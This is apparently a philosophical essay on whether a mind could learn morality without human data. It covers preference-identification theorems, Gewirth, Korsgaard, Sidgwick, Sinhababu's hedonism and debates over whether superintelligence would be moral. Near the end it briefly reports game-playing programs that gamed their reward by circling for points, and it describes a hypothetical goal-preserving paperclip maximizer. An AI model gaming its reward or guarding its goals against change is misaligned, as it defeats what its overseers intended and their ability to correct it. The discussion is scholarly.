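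MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) sets out Nicholas Sturgeon's reply that the wrongness is relevant to the onlooker's judgement. If the children had done nothing wrong, they would have been doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and the onlooker would probably not have objected. Sturgeon also argues that Hitler would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews if he had not been morally depraved, and that the American anti-slavery movement would have grown more slowly if slavery had been less bad.

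Harman might instead have been asking whether the onlooker would have made the same judgement if the children had done exactly what they did, but it had not been wrong. Sturgeon accepts that the answer may be yes, but says that physics fails the same test. If vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, a physicist who believed otherwise would still report seeing a proton.

Another objection is that Hitler's beliefs and desires explain what he did without any mention of depravity. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), Sturgeon answers that having those beliefs and desires is what made him depraved, so the two explanations are compatible. Leiter (2001), in *Moral facts and best explanations*, objects that nobody has shown that moral facts belong in the *best* account of the world. Sturgeon's examples may show only that some reasonable explanations mention moral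 facts.

Even if Sturgeon is right, the visitors could not use his method to start learning moral values. To work out what Hitler would have done without his depravity, Sturgeon assumes that only a depraved person would give the orders Hitler gave. Visitors who did not already believe this could know all the facts that made Hitler depraved, including everything he thought and wanted, and predict everything he did, without ever concluding that he was depraved.

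In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) proposes that goodness is a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation, art and control over one's own life. These things tend to support each other, with help from mutual respect, democracy and education. Health is similar, since it has many parts that usually occur together and no exact definition. On this view, finding out what people need requires observation, as in any other science. Boyd thinks people learned about the value of democracy partly by trying it.

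Visitors who watched people without hearing their moral judgements could learn a great deal about this cluster. But Boyd thinks moral inquiry must also begin with some roughly true moral beliefs, just as scientists can improve their theories only if they begin with some that are roughly true. He argues that humans had such beliefs to start from because evolution made them able to recognize many of their own and each other's needs.

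The visitors might describe the cluster perfectly without knowing that goodness consists of it. Pigden would count "goodness is this cluster" as a moral premise, so a view like Boyd's is compatible with Hume's claim. Boyd supports the premise with a theory of what moral words refer to, but that theory relies on how people use the word "good".

Sinhababu (2022), in *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions*, proposes another method that does not depend on deduction. It sorts beliefs by the mental processes that produced them, then checks how reliable each process is, for example by counting how often it leads to true non-moral beliefs or to contradictions. Suppose 60% of the non-moral beliefs people form in anger are false, but only 10% of those they form after calm reflection. Moral beliefs formed in anger would then deserve less confidence than those formed calmly.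 All the evidence is non-moral, but the method needs some moral beliefs to evaluate, so the visitors would have to use their own or collect ours.

### Policies, planners and reward functions

Visitors who only want to know what people value face these problems too. The models of the Moral Machine are based on the assumption that people try to save the side they care about more. The models would make exactly the same predictions if every weight had the opposite sign and people tried to save the side they cared about less.

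Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this point. They use three terms:

- A *policy*, π, is a complete rule for behaviour. It specifies what a person would do in every possible situation.
- A *reward function*, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, for how much the person wants it.
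- A *planner*, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy. It includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes.

An account of a person consists of a planner *p* and a reward function *R*. It fits the person's behaviour if the planner, given that reward function, produces the person's policy π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more observation cannot help the observer choose between accounts that fit.

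**Theorem 1.** For every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

*Proof.* Let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. Then *p*(*R*) = π.

So if nothing is known about how people plan, any set of wants fits any behaviour.

### Three accounts of a person who eats cake

Suppose Ada has cake and fruit in her kitchen and eats the cake every day. Here are three accounts of her behaviour:

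| Account | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants cake and plans well | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| She hates cake and plans perversely | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
| She wants nothing and acts by habit | 0 | 0 | Picks cake, whatever the rewards |

Ada will eat cake if she wants it, if she works against her own wish to avoid it, or if she has a habit of eating it. Hiding the cake would not help to decide between these explanations. If she searches for it, she may be doing so because she wants it, against her own wishes, or out of habit. Asking her doesn't help either, because the same three explanations could account for her answer.

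Anyone who wants to help Ada has reason to care which account is true. Suppose a helper must either give her cake or take it away. If she loves cake, getting it is worth 1 and losing it is worth −1. If she hates cake, these values are reversed. Compared with the best choice, a wrong guess loses 2 points and a coin toss loses 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that limits how much caution can help. For any strategy, there is some reward function on which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible strategy could lose.

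The account on which Ada wants cake and plans well sounds sensible, but it becomes absurd when extended in the same way to the rest of her life. It then gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, which implies that she wanted to dial every wrong number she dialled. Armstrong and Mindermann call this account degenerate, along with the one on which she hates everything she does and the one on which she acts only by habit. Such accounts explain nothing because they only copy a person's behaviour into the rewards or the planner.

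### Why simplicity does not decide between them

Many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. For example, "the sun rises every day" is simpler than "the sun rises every day until next Tuesday". The same preference, often called Occam's razor, might seem to rule out the strange accounts of Ada.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can work out the policy with a short program, so

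K(π) ≤ K(*p*, *R*) + *a*,

where *a* is the length of that program. And anyone who has the policy can write down the habit account by adding a short instruction, "always do this". If that instruction has length *b*, then

K(habit account) ≤ K(π) + *b* ≤ K(*p*, *R*) + *a* + *b*.

This holds for every account that fits, including the correct one. Suppose Ada's policy takes a million bits to describe, and *a* and *b* are 100 bits each. No account that fits can be shorter than 999,900 bits, and the habit account takes at most 1,000,100, so the correct account can be at most 200 bits shorter than the habit account.

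An advantage of 200 bits could still be decisive, because one common way of preferring simpler theories halves a theory's probability for each extra bit. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also argue, without proving it, that the correct account is longer than the degenerate ones. It has to specify which of Ada's actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are, and her behaviour alone doesn't settle this. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A correct account of these people would have to specify how much of each offer was due to the digits.

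A different argument works even if the correct account is fairly short. For any planner *p*, define its opposite, −*p*, as the planner that treats every reward as a penalty and every penalty as a reward. In symbols, (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

So every account has an opposite that fits equally well, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and always plans to get the reverse of what they want. The two accounts differ only by two minus signs. Which one is slightly shorter may depend on details of the programming language, such as whether "pick the highest" takes fewer symbols than "pick the lowest".

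Armstrong and Mindermann's results about simplicity hold only in what they call a "reasonable" programming language, where steps such as reversing a sign or turning a policy into a habit take little code. They admit that the results fail in a language with the correct account of human beings built in, but such a language would already contain what we were supposed to learn from simplicity.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. The habit account runs about as fast as the policy itself, so including running time in the measure does not rule it out. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would still allow an account in which Ada acts by habit in half of all situations and wants exactly what she does in the other half.

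### Assumptions that fill the gap

People often work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions" concern which wants are likely and what counts as choosing reasonably well.

Researchers who infer what people want from their behaviour often assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Under the formula that the Moral Machine models used, someone who values fruit at 0 chooses cake 73% of the time if they value cake at 1, and 27% of the time if they value it at −1. Each day that Ada eats cake therefore multiplies the odds that she values it at 1 rather than −1 by about 2.7, and ten days multiply them by about 22,000.

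A single assumption almost rules out the possibility that she hates cake. But the assumption can mislead when people repeat the same mistake. If a smoker wants to quit and fails every day for ten years, the same calculation would make it almost certain that the smoker wants to smoke.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022) conclude in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that value learning must be at least partly supervised. In supervised learning, someone gives the learner correct answers for some of the examples, while in unsupervised learning the learner gets only the raw data. Behaviour is raw data, so someone has to add that a choice was a mistake or that a person was angry, and each label brings in a normative assumption. Programmers may add these assumptions without noticing when they correct what look like obvious errors.

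### Whether the assumptions are moral judgements

If the missing assumptions were all moral judgements, nobody could learn human values from behaviour without first accepting some human morality. Gorman and Armstrong give examples of different kinds. One is that a person red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, which is a claim about minds. But they add that the anger "is not a positive thing", which is closer to an evaluation. Other examples are openly evaluative, such as the rule that moral values matter more than tastes, or the instruction to remove a person's unconscious prejudices. Someone proud of those prejudices might reject that instruction.

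The assumption that people usually seek what they want does not seem to be a moral one. It may even be part of what wanting is, in which case nobody could really hate what she always sought. The visitors could use this assumption to work out what a murderer wants as easily as what a nurse wants, without approving of either.

Assumptions about mistakes are harder to classify. To decide whether someone is failing to quit smoking or secretly wants to smoke, the visitors would need a standard of choosing well, and people disagree about what that is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break a rule of decision theory. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued with them. If no standard is uniquely correct, there may be no single answer to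 what these people want, although a standard for choosing between gambles is still not a moral standard.

So the visitors might learn much of what people want without relying on any human moral judgements. But they would need evaluative assumptions to correct those wants, or to decide which should take priority when two conflict.

### What the visitors already know about minds

The theorem applies to an observer who prefers short descriptions and knows only a person's behaviour. The visitors know more, because they have minds of their own. They have presumably wanted things, made plans and got some of them wrong. They could begin by supposing that people are somewhat like them, and that someone who wants cake and believes there is some in the cupboard will open the cupboard. De Font-Reaulx's method of predicting some values from others also relies on this kind of knowledge.

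How well this works depends on how similar the visitors are to us. A species that bares its teeth only in anger might see Ada smile at her cake and conclude that she hates it. Even people from different cultures misread each other. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

Knowing about evolution would not let the visitors infer values either. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so an animal that hated surviving but always planned against its own preferences would survive just as well as one that liked surviving.

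Brain scans might help more. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one other hand could beat, but Bob has been playing confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her choice is the same either way, but the calculation behind it is different. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50%, she seems to want money. If she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below 50%, she seems to want to flatter him.

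This works only if the part of the program labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and brains have no such labels. The visitors could look for brain activity that rises when Alice's cards improve, but they would still have to decide whether it represents her chance of winning or, say, her fear of embarrassing Bob. To decide, they would need a theory of how brain activity represents the world. That theory would be hard to find, but it would not obviously be a moral one.

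### From what people want to what is right

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's problem, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". But even a correct reward function only describes what someone wants, so an observer who knew what everyone wants would still face Hume's problem of how to get from those facts to what anyone ought to do.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies Hume's claim to AI systems that learn from human choices. Someone who prefers one answer to another may be acting on a moral commitment or a whim, going along with other people, or misunderstanding the options. Given ordinary assumptions about minds, a person who makes the same choice a hundred times is probably not acting on a whim, so Spizzirri goes too far in arguing that no amount of further behaviour can settle which explanation is right. But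 further behaviour does not show what people *ought* to choose.

Spizzirri also draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. If Berlin is right, there may be no correct reward function, because a reward function puts everything on one scale.

Moral realists could reply that there are objective moral facts and that human behaviour is evidence of them. Spizzirri answers that realists disagree about what those facts are. Even if moral facts exist, it is unclear how anyone could tell whether a system had learned them or only the biases of the people it observed. If realism is true, the problem is to estimate moral facts from human behaviour, and Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can do this.

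The reply is fair, but estimation is sometimes possible. People can check a thermometer against melting ice because they have another reason to believe ice melts at 0°C. To check whether human behaviour is a good guide to morality, the visitors would need either independent knowledge of some moral claims or a reason to think people are reliable about morality. Boyd argues that evolution made people good at recognizing human needs. This would make them reliable about morality only if he is also right that goodness consists of meeting those needs.

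Spizzirri recommends that AI systems keep revising their values through contact with the world instead of pursuing a fixed description of them. This might keep a system from acting on an outdated description, but as Spizzirri acknowledges, new data about behaviour does not show what is right merely because it is recent. The system would still need some way to tell whether a revision was an improvement.

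## Whether reason or one's own experience could teach morality

Visitors who knew every non-moral fact would still need a moral belief to start from, and they could not learn one from us without human data. Philosophers have suggested that a thinker could find one by considering what it is to act, by recognizing that some principles are obviously true, or by attending to its own pleasures and pains.

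### Gewirth's argument from action

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose, even a bad one, has to accept that other agents have rights. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, a burglar must think breaking into homes is worth doing, at least by his own standards, or he would not do it.

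The argument is about what an agent must think, so its steps are in the first person:

1. I am acting for a purpose, which I regard as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve my purposes, so I must have them.
3. Suppose I deny that I have a right to them. I then deny that other people ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone.
4. If it is false that they ought to leave these things alone, they may take them away.
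5. If they may take them away, it is permissible for me not to have them. But this contradicts my claim that I must have them.
6. So I have to claim a right to freedom and well-being.
7. My reason for claiming it is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
8. Every agent can give the same reason, so I have to accept that all agents have this right.

Freedom here means controlling one's actions through informed, unforced choices. Well-being includes life, health, food, and protection from theft and broken promises. If the argument works, the burglar has to accept that his victims have a right not to be robbed.

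The visitors could go through all eight steps without knowing that human beings exist. But they would not quite reach moral truth, because the conclusion is only that every rational agent must *believe* that agents have rights. A claim can be true even if nobody could coherently make it. Nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe it is", yet both parts of that sentence can be true at once. Similarly, an agent might have no rights even if it could not deny having them without contradiction.

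### Whether my needs give you a duty

The contradiction in step 5 is the most disputed part of the argument. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth replies to the philosopher Martin Golding, who thinks that there is no contradiction. Chess illustrates Golding's point. A player can think that she must keep her queen to win and still accept that her opponent may take it. She doesn't contradict herself, because "must" refers to what she needs and "may" refers to what the rules allow.

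Gewirth answers that in his argument "must" and "may" both refer to the agent's own needs. The right the agent claims in step 6 is only "prudential", meaning it rests on the agent's own interests, and it becomes a moral right when the agent extends it to everyone. If the two words have the same basis, the contradiction is real. But then "other people may not take my freedom" means little more than "my purposes will suffer if they do", and other people could agree with that and still take the agent's freedom.

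Golding also suggests that an amoralist could avoid the words "right" and "ought". Gewirth thinks this is impossible for anyone who wants to stay alive. Suppose an amoralist in a burning building can survive only by running down the stairs. He has to think that he ought to run. He must then think that he ought to be free to run, and therefore that everyone else ought to keep out of his way.

The last of these thoughts doesn't follow from the others. If two people are swimming towards the only empty place in a lifeboat, and each needs it to survive, then each needs the other to give way. But neither has to think that the other *ought* to give way, since each can see that the other has just as strong a reason to keep swimming.

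Step 8 is more secure. De Maagt, who discusses Gewirth in a paper on Christine Korsgaard, says nobody would deny the principle behind it, which is that if having one feature is enough to give me a second, it is enough to give the second to anyone else who has the first. An agent can't avoid this by claiming rights only because it is unusually clever. If it became less clever, it would still need freedom and would still claim a right to it, so cleverness can't be the real reason for its claim.

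However, generalizing a claim doesn't make it stronger. If I can show only that *from my point of view* others ought to leave me alone, I have to accept that from each agent's point of view, others ought to leave that agent alone. All the agents could accept this and still go on fighting.

*Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024), a defence of Gewirth, argues that a prudent agent has to identify with the role of an agent in general. On this view, the burglar should claim a right to what all agents need, and not to what his own plans require, such as a crowbar. Someone who thinks of himself this way is already much closer to treating others as equals. But the burglar could also protect his interests by thinking of himself as one particular burglar, and it is hard to see what mistake in reasoning he would be making.

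### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard begins with the human ability to question impulses. A person who wants to do something can ask whether the desire is a good reason to do it. She answers by relying on some idea of herself, as a doctor, a mother or a friend. A doctor, for example, has a reason to get up at night when a patient needs her.

People need such identities because they are reflective animals who cannot act without reasons. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who takes any reason seriously must value her own humanity, meaning her nature as a being who chooses for reasons. Beings from another planet could also have humanity in this sense.

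Korsgaard accepts that consistency alone does not lead from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people. I can admit that your humanity matters to you just as mine does to me, and still not care about yours. To close this gap, she argues that reasons are never private. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that a word only one person could ever understand would have no meaning, because nothing would count as using it wrongly. She thinks reasons must also be things people can share.

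Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks whether you would want the same done to you. You would resent it, and you would think your tormentor was obliged to stop. Since you would expect this simply because you are *someone*, you have to accept that the stranger can expect it too. Korsgaard thinks you cannot avoid this conclusion by treating the question as mere noise, because you understand the words.

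But people can understand a reason without sharing it. A chess player knows why her opponent wants her queen, but this gives her no reason to surrender it. De Maagt reports wide agreement that the argument about public reasons fails to show that we must value everyone's humanity.

In other work, Korsgaard compares humanity to citizenship. If I may vote because I am a citizen, I can't deny that other citizens may vote too. Likewise, if my power of rational choice is what gives me value, it must give the same value to everyone who has it. De Maagt accepts this step but argues that the earlier steps establish too little. On the best version of the argument, which De Maagt takes from Robert Stern, I value myself as a rational agent merely by making rational choices. I can then hardly fail to value myself, whatever I do. So the requirement to value myself rules out almost nothing I might do to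 myself, and extending it to other people rules out almost nothing I might do to them.

Stern's version also assumes that things do not give us reasons by being valuable in themselves. Visitors who thought that knowledge or pleasure was good no matter who chose it could reject the argument by denying this assumption.

### Declining to be an agent

David Enoch objects to deriving morality from agency. Suppose that valuing humanity is part of being an agent, just as moving bishops diagonally is part of playing chess. Someone who doesn't care about playing chess has no reason to move bishops diagonally. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being as similar to an agent as possible but lacking whatever agency requires. If a shmagent is told that it isn't really acting, it can answer that it doesn't care about being an agent.

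One reply is that nobody can decline to be an agent as they might decline to play a game. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already trying to decide on the basis of reasons, which is what agents do. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* replies that being an agent could give us reasons to act even if we had no reason to be agents, just as parents have reasons to feed their children even if they had no reason to become parents. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also argues that philosophers have greatly overestimated the force of Enoch's objection, and that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency comes from.

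These replies may be good enough for beings who are already agents in the sense the arguments require, but the visitors might not be. Gewirth's argument applies to anything that acts for purposes and regards them as good, which probably includes most minds that could do physics. Korsgaard's applies only to minds that question their own impulses. She would say that any scientist does this, because science involves asking what one ought to believe, but a species could question its beliefs about the world without questioning its desires.

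### Sidgwick's axioms

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a few moral principles are self-evident, meaning that anyone who understands them and thinks carefully can see that they are true. *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) contains three that he considered especially important:

- *Justice.* If an action is right for one person and wrong for another, there must be some difference between them or their circumstances, beyond the fact that they are two different people.
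- *Prudence.* A smaller good now is not better than a greater good later just because it comes sooner.
- *Benevolence.* One individual's good is no more important than anyone else's when considered from the point of view of the universe, and a rational being should aim at good in general.

The visitors could consider these principles as easily as we can, since none of them mentions human beings. But the principles don't specify what is good. A society that allowed everyone to torture everyone else would satisfy the axiom of justice. Sidgwick needed further arguments to conclude that the good is pleasure.

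The axiom of benevolence has the most moral content and is also the easiest to doubt. An egoist could agree that, from an impartial point of view, no one's good matters more than anyone else's, and still ask why that should affect his own aims. Sidgwick thought it was also reasonable for people to pursue their own greatest happiness, and he never found a way to show that they should give it up when it conflicted with everyone else's. Since Sidgwick could not find a self-evident axiom that settles this conflict, the visitors may not find one either.

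Any appeal to self-evidence also needs a way to tell an obvious truth from a strong conviction, since evolution could make a belief feel obvious whether or not it was true. Sidgwick required that a principle be clear, survive careful reflection, not conflict with other self-evident principles, and not be rejected by other competent judges. The visitors could apply the last test by asking each other, which would give them some protection against individual mistakes but none against a mistake their whole species made.

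### Moral truths as truths about concepts

Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau have a different explanation of how some moral claims could be known by reflection. In *The Moral Fixed Points* (2014), they argue that these claims are true because of the concepts they contain, in the way that "bachelors are unmarried" is true. Their examples include the claims that there is always something wrong with killing people for fun and that there is some reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy. On their view, a code under which there was nothing wrong with killing for fun would not be a morality at all.

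They limit this to beings like us in circumstances like ours. The limit could matter a great deal for the visitors. If they came back to life every morning, killing one might be no worse than interrupting a conversation.

People who reject such claims are also probably not confused about concepts. Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, points out that believing wearing shoes is wrong would be ridiculous but not incoherent, whereas believing wearing shoes is being barefoot would be incoherent. Someone who sees nothing wrong with killing for fun likewise seems monstrous rather than conceptually confused. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can answer that conceptual mistakes are not always obvious. For example, a student may know what a prime number is and still wrongly believe there is a largest one.

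Another difficulty is that a conceptual truth doesn't show that anything fits the concept. The concept of a witch includes having magical powers, but there are no witches. Someone who thinks nothing is morally wrong could accept that *if* anything were wrong, killing for fun would be.

The visitors would also have to acquire the concept of moral wrongness before they could reflect on it. A person who had never heard of marriage could not work out by reflection that bachelors are unmarried. Korsgaard believes that alien scientists would share our most general evaluative concepts, such as "right" and "good", because anyone who asks what to believe already has the idea of getting an answer right. She describes these concepts as names for problems, such as what to do and what to aim for. The visitors would face the same problems but might solve them differently from us, just as human societies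 have differed from one another in their ideas of sin, dishonour and moral wrongness.

They could also invent a concept that applied by definition to killing for fun, but they could just as easily invent one that applied to refusing to kill for fun. Each would have its own conceptual truths, and neither definition would show which concept should guide their actions. But if they already blamed each other for some actions and had a word for what those actions had in common, their concept might be close enough to ours for reflection to lead them to some of the same truths.

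### The argument from introspected pleasure

Sinhababu thinks that pleasure and pain provide moral knowledge directly. His argument has three premises:

1. The reliability of a way of forming beliefs is the probability that the beliefs it produces are true.
2. Introspection is a reliable way of coming to believe that pleasure is good.
3. No other way of forming moral beliefs is independently reliable.
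4. So pleasure is probably the only good thing.

The first premise is the definition on which he bases his method of judging beliefs by the processes that produced them. If a process produces 1,000 beliefs and 954 are true, we should be 95.4% confident in any one of them when we know nothing else about it.

Sinhababu supports the second premise by comparing pleasure with sound. Someone who pays attention to the experience of hearing a sound can tell that the experience has a certain volume. He thinks that someone who pays attention to pleasure can similarly tell that it is good. He argues that since introspection is reliable about experiences in general, we should also trust it about the goodness of pleasure, just as Galileo trusted his telescope when he turned it from distant objects on Earth to the moons of Jupiter.

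The third premise relies mainly on moral disagreement. If half of humanity approves of slavery and half condemns it, then half of humanity is wrong, and the process that produced most of these beliefs cannot be very reliable. Sinhababu's *The epistemic argument for hedonism* gives an example from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus's son hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. The poem presents this as part of a happy ending. Other processes, such as trusting a wise friend, are reliable only if the beliefs that go into them are true. Sinhababu concludes that people should give up all their moral beliefs except the belief that pleasure is good and displeasure is bad, and any beliefs that follow from it.

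If he is right, visitors with feelings of their own could learn morality just by noticing what those feelings are like, without any human data.

The second premise is the weakest. A process can be reliable overall and still be wrong about one subject. In the example with 1,000 beliefs, 46 are false, and these could include every belief about goodness. People could test Galileo's telescope by looking at distant towers through it and then walking up to them, but nobody has an independent way to check whether introspection is right about goodness.

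"Good" may also have two meanings here. Introspection can certainly show that pleasure *feels* good, but it is less clear whether it can show that having the feeling is a good thing. A torturer who enjoys his work would find through introspection that his pleasure feels good, as anyone else's does. Sinhababu has to say that this pleasure is a good thing, though the victim's pain may far outweigh it. Many people would reject that, but he would answer that their objection comes from an unreliable process.

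Joe Carlsmith's essay *Against meta-ethical hedonism* discusses the defence that we experience the goodness of pleasure as directly as the redness of red, with no gap between how it seems and how it is. Carlsmith objects that if value is something beyond pleasure, direct awareness of pleasure does not make anyone aware of value. Sinhababu can avoid this objection because he thinks goodness and pleasure are the same thing, just as water and H<sub>2</sub>O are. But the visitors could then know what pleasure is like without learning that it is goodness, just as people knew water long before they knew its chemistry.

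Korsgaard disagrees with Sinhababu about what we find by introspection. She argues that nausea, migraines and pinpricks have no sensation in common, and that we call them all painful because we are inclined to fight them. This would explain why lying down or taking a tranquillizer can make pain less horrible without changing the sensations. On her view, an animal in pain perceives a reason to change its condition. The reason is the threat to the animal, and the pain is only how the animal notices it. If she is right, we can learn by introspection that we are fighting something, but not whether we are right to fight it.

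### From my pain to everyone's

Even if I could learn by introspection that my own pain is bad, I would need another step to conclude that yours is bad too. Sinhababu takes this step by induction. I notice that my experiences of sound have volume, so I expect yours to have volume too. Likewise, if I notice that my pleasure is good, I should expect yours to be good.

Whether this works depends on what kind of word "bad" is. If it is like "loud", it describes the experience itself, and your pain is bad in the same way as mine. But it might be like "nearby". When I notice that my shoes are nearby, I can infer that your shoes are probably near you, but not that they are near me. Similarly, I might infer that your pain is bad for you without learning whether I should care.

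Introspection cannot settle which of these readings is right. Every pain I have examined was my own, so I have never found one that was bad but not bad for me, and both readings fit everything I have felt equally well. Sinhababu is right that facts about experience can be objective. If you are in pain, that is a fact whatever anyone thinks about it. But an objective fact can still be relative to a person, like the fact that your shoes are near you, so this objectivity doesn't show that pain is bad rather than only bad for the person who feels it.

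Sinhababu tries to avoid the problem with another argument. He defines "good" as whatever should please every possible being that can have pleasant or unpleasant feelings and take them to represent reality. He argues that feelings, like sensations, should be accurate. Different things please different beings, so he thinks pleasure can be accurate in the same way for all of them only if it resembles what it represents, as a quotation repeats the words it quotes. Only pleasure resembles pleasure, so he concludes that pleasure is what should please everyone.

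Feelings probably don't have to resemble what they are about. Fear of a bear seems accurate if the bear is dangerous, even if the bear itself is not afraid. If a feeling can be accurate without resembling its object, perhaps every possible being should also be pleased by justice or knowledge.

A simpler argument is that suffering is self-evidently bad, so anyone who has suffered has enough evidence to know it. Perhaps conscious beings can know that suffering matters without being told, just as they know that consciousness exists. If an alien claimed to prefer a life of suffering, we might suspect that we had mistranslated the claim.

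We would probably be right, but the reason may have more to do with the meaning of "suffering" than with morality. If an experience counts as suffering partly because the creature having it wants it to stop, then no alien could want to suffer for its own sake. That would be true by definition, and would not give anyone a reason to prevent the suffering of others. If other minds found very different values self-evident, they could defend those values in the same way.

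### Minds that feel nothing

A mind that felt no pleasure or pain could not learn by introspection that pleasure is good or that pain is bad. It might still learn a great deal about them. Just as a blind scientist can use an instrument to find out which lemons are yellow, an unfeeling mind could learn which injuries make animals cry out and avoid the place where they were hurt.

But a mind that cannot have pleasant or unpleasant feelings could not learn that pain is bad by the only method Sinhababu thinks is reliable. It would have to trust someone who had felt pain. If humans were the only beings it knew who had felt pain, it would have to learn this part of morality from humans. Sinhababu's definition of "good" would not apply to such a mind either, because the definition covers only beings that can have these feelings.

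Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that an AI system could reason about morality, form intentions to do what is right, and revise its own principles without having any feelings. Theories that explain moral judgement by emotions, desires or intuitions might then not apply to the system, even if they are correct about humans. Gewirth's argument would be more useful to such a system than Sinhababu's, because Gewirth's requires purposes but not feelings.

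### Arguments that do not move every mind

Even if the visitors learned what is right, through reason or experience, they might not care. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that no argument could persuade every possible mind. A mind is a physical system, and its response to an argument depends on how it works. For any argument that persuades one mind, someone could in principle build another that responds to it differently.

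This is true of all arguments, including good ones about facts. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that expects the future to be unlike the past. If someone objects that this way of thinking has always failed, the mind takes that as evidence that it will work next time. The objection is still good, even though it does not persuade this mind.

Gewirth claims that agents who deny others' rights contradict themselves, but he does not claim that they will stop when they find out, so Yudkowsky's point does not refute him. It does limit what Gewirth's argument could achieve, because an agent can notice a contradiction in its beliefs and carry on, especially if removing the contradiction would mean giving up something it wants.

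### Whether intelligence brings moral concern

Some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent mind would probably come to care about morality. Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may have a common root. He cited the cognitive deficits of psychopathic people in support. If he is right, it might be hard to remove a highly intelligent system's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve other problems.

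In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies by separating moral reasoning from goals. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. On this view, a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, might be better than anyone at answering moral questions. But if its only goal were to make paperclips, it would have no motive to act on the answers. It would usually have no motive to change its goal either, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

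Dung's reply succeeds against the claim that moral understanding guarantees moral behaviour. It is less effective against Railton, who suggests only that the two are likely to develop together. People sometimes change their deepest goals after thinking about them, but Dung answers that humans may not change their most basic drives, such as the drive to eat, and that AI systems may differ from humans.

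Railton's suggestion is a more promising explanation of how the visitors could come to *know* about morality. Anyone who deals with other creatures has to learn what they want and what hurts them. But swindlers often learn this very well too, so learning it doesn't ensure that someone will act morally.

Olle Häggström describes another argument that a superintelligence would be moral. If objective moral truths exist and can be known, a superintelligence would know them. And if motivational internalism is true, a superintelligence could not sincerely judge that it ought to do something without being motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% favoured internalism. The share who favour both is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because realists are more likely than others to reject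 internalism.

Dung argues that internalism would not make anyone safer even if it were true, because it is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, but everyone would still be dead. Dung also points out that programmers can train an AI system to pursue almost any goal they can express as a numerical reward. Some game-playing programs have learned to collect points by going round in circles forever, which takes skill but achieves nothing. Dung leaves open whether the much broader abilities of a superintelligence could develop under just any reward.

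### Thinking further and seeing more

In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) propose improving the moral reasoning of AI systems instead of teaching them to copy human verdicts. They argue that human judgements reflect the limits of human brains, so a system that imitated them would copy those limits too. They describe moral reasoning in terms of breadth, roughly how many individuals and relationships a thinker considers separately, and depth, how far ahead the thinker follows the consequences. No finite mind can have unlimited amounts of both.

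Their main example is a network of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can punish any of the five. Punishment makes people less extreme at first but leaves them resentful. The best policy gets the score closest to zero:

| How far ahead the moderator looks | Punish both extremists | Punish the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −0.297 | −0.088 |
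| 10 steps | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

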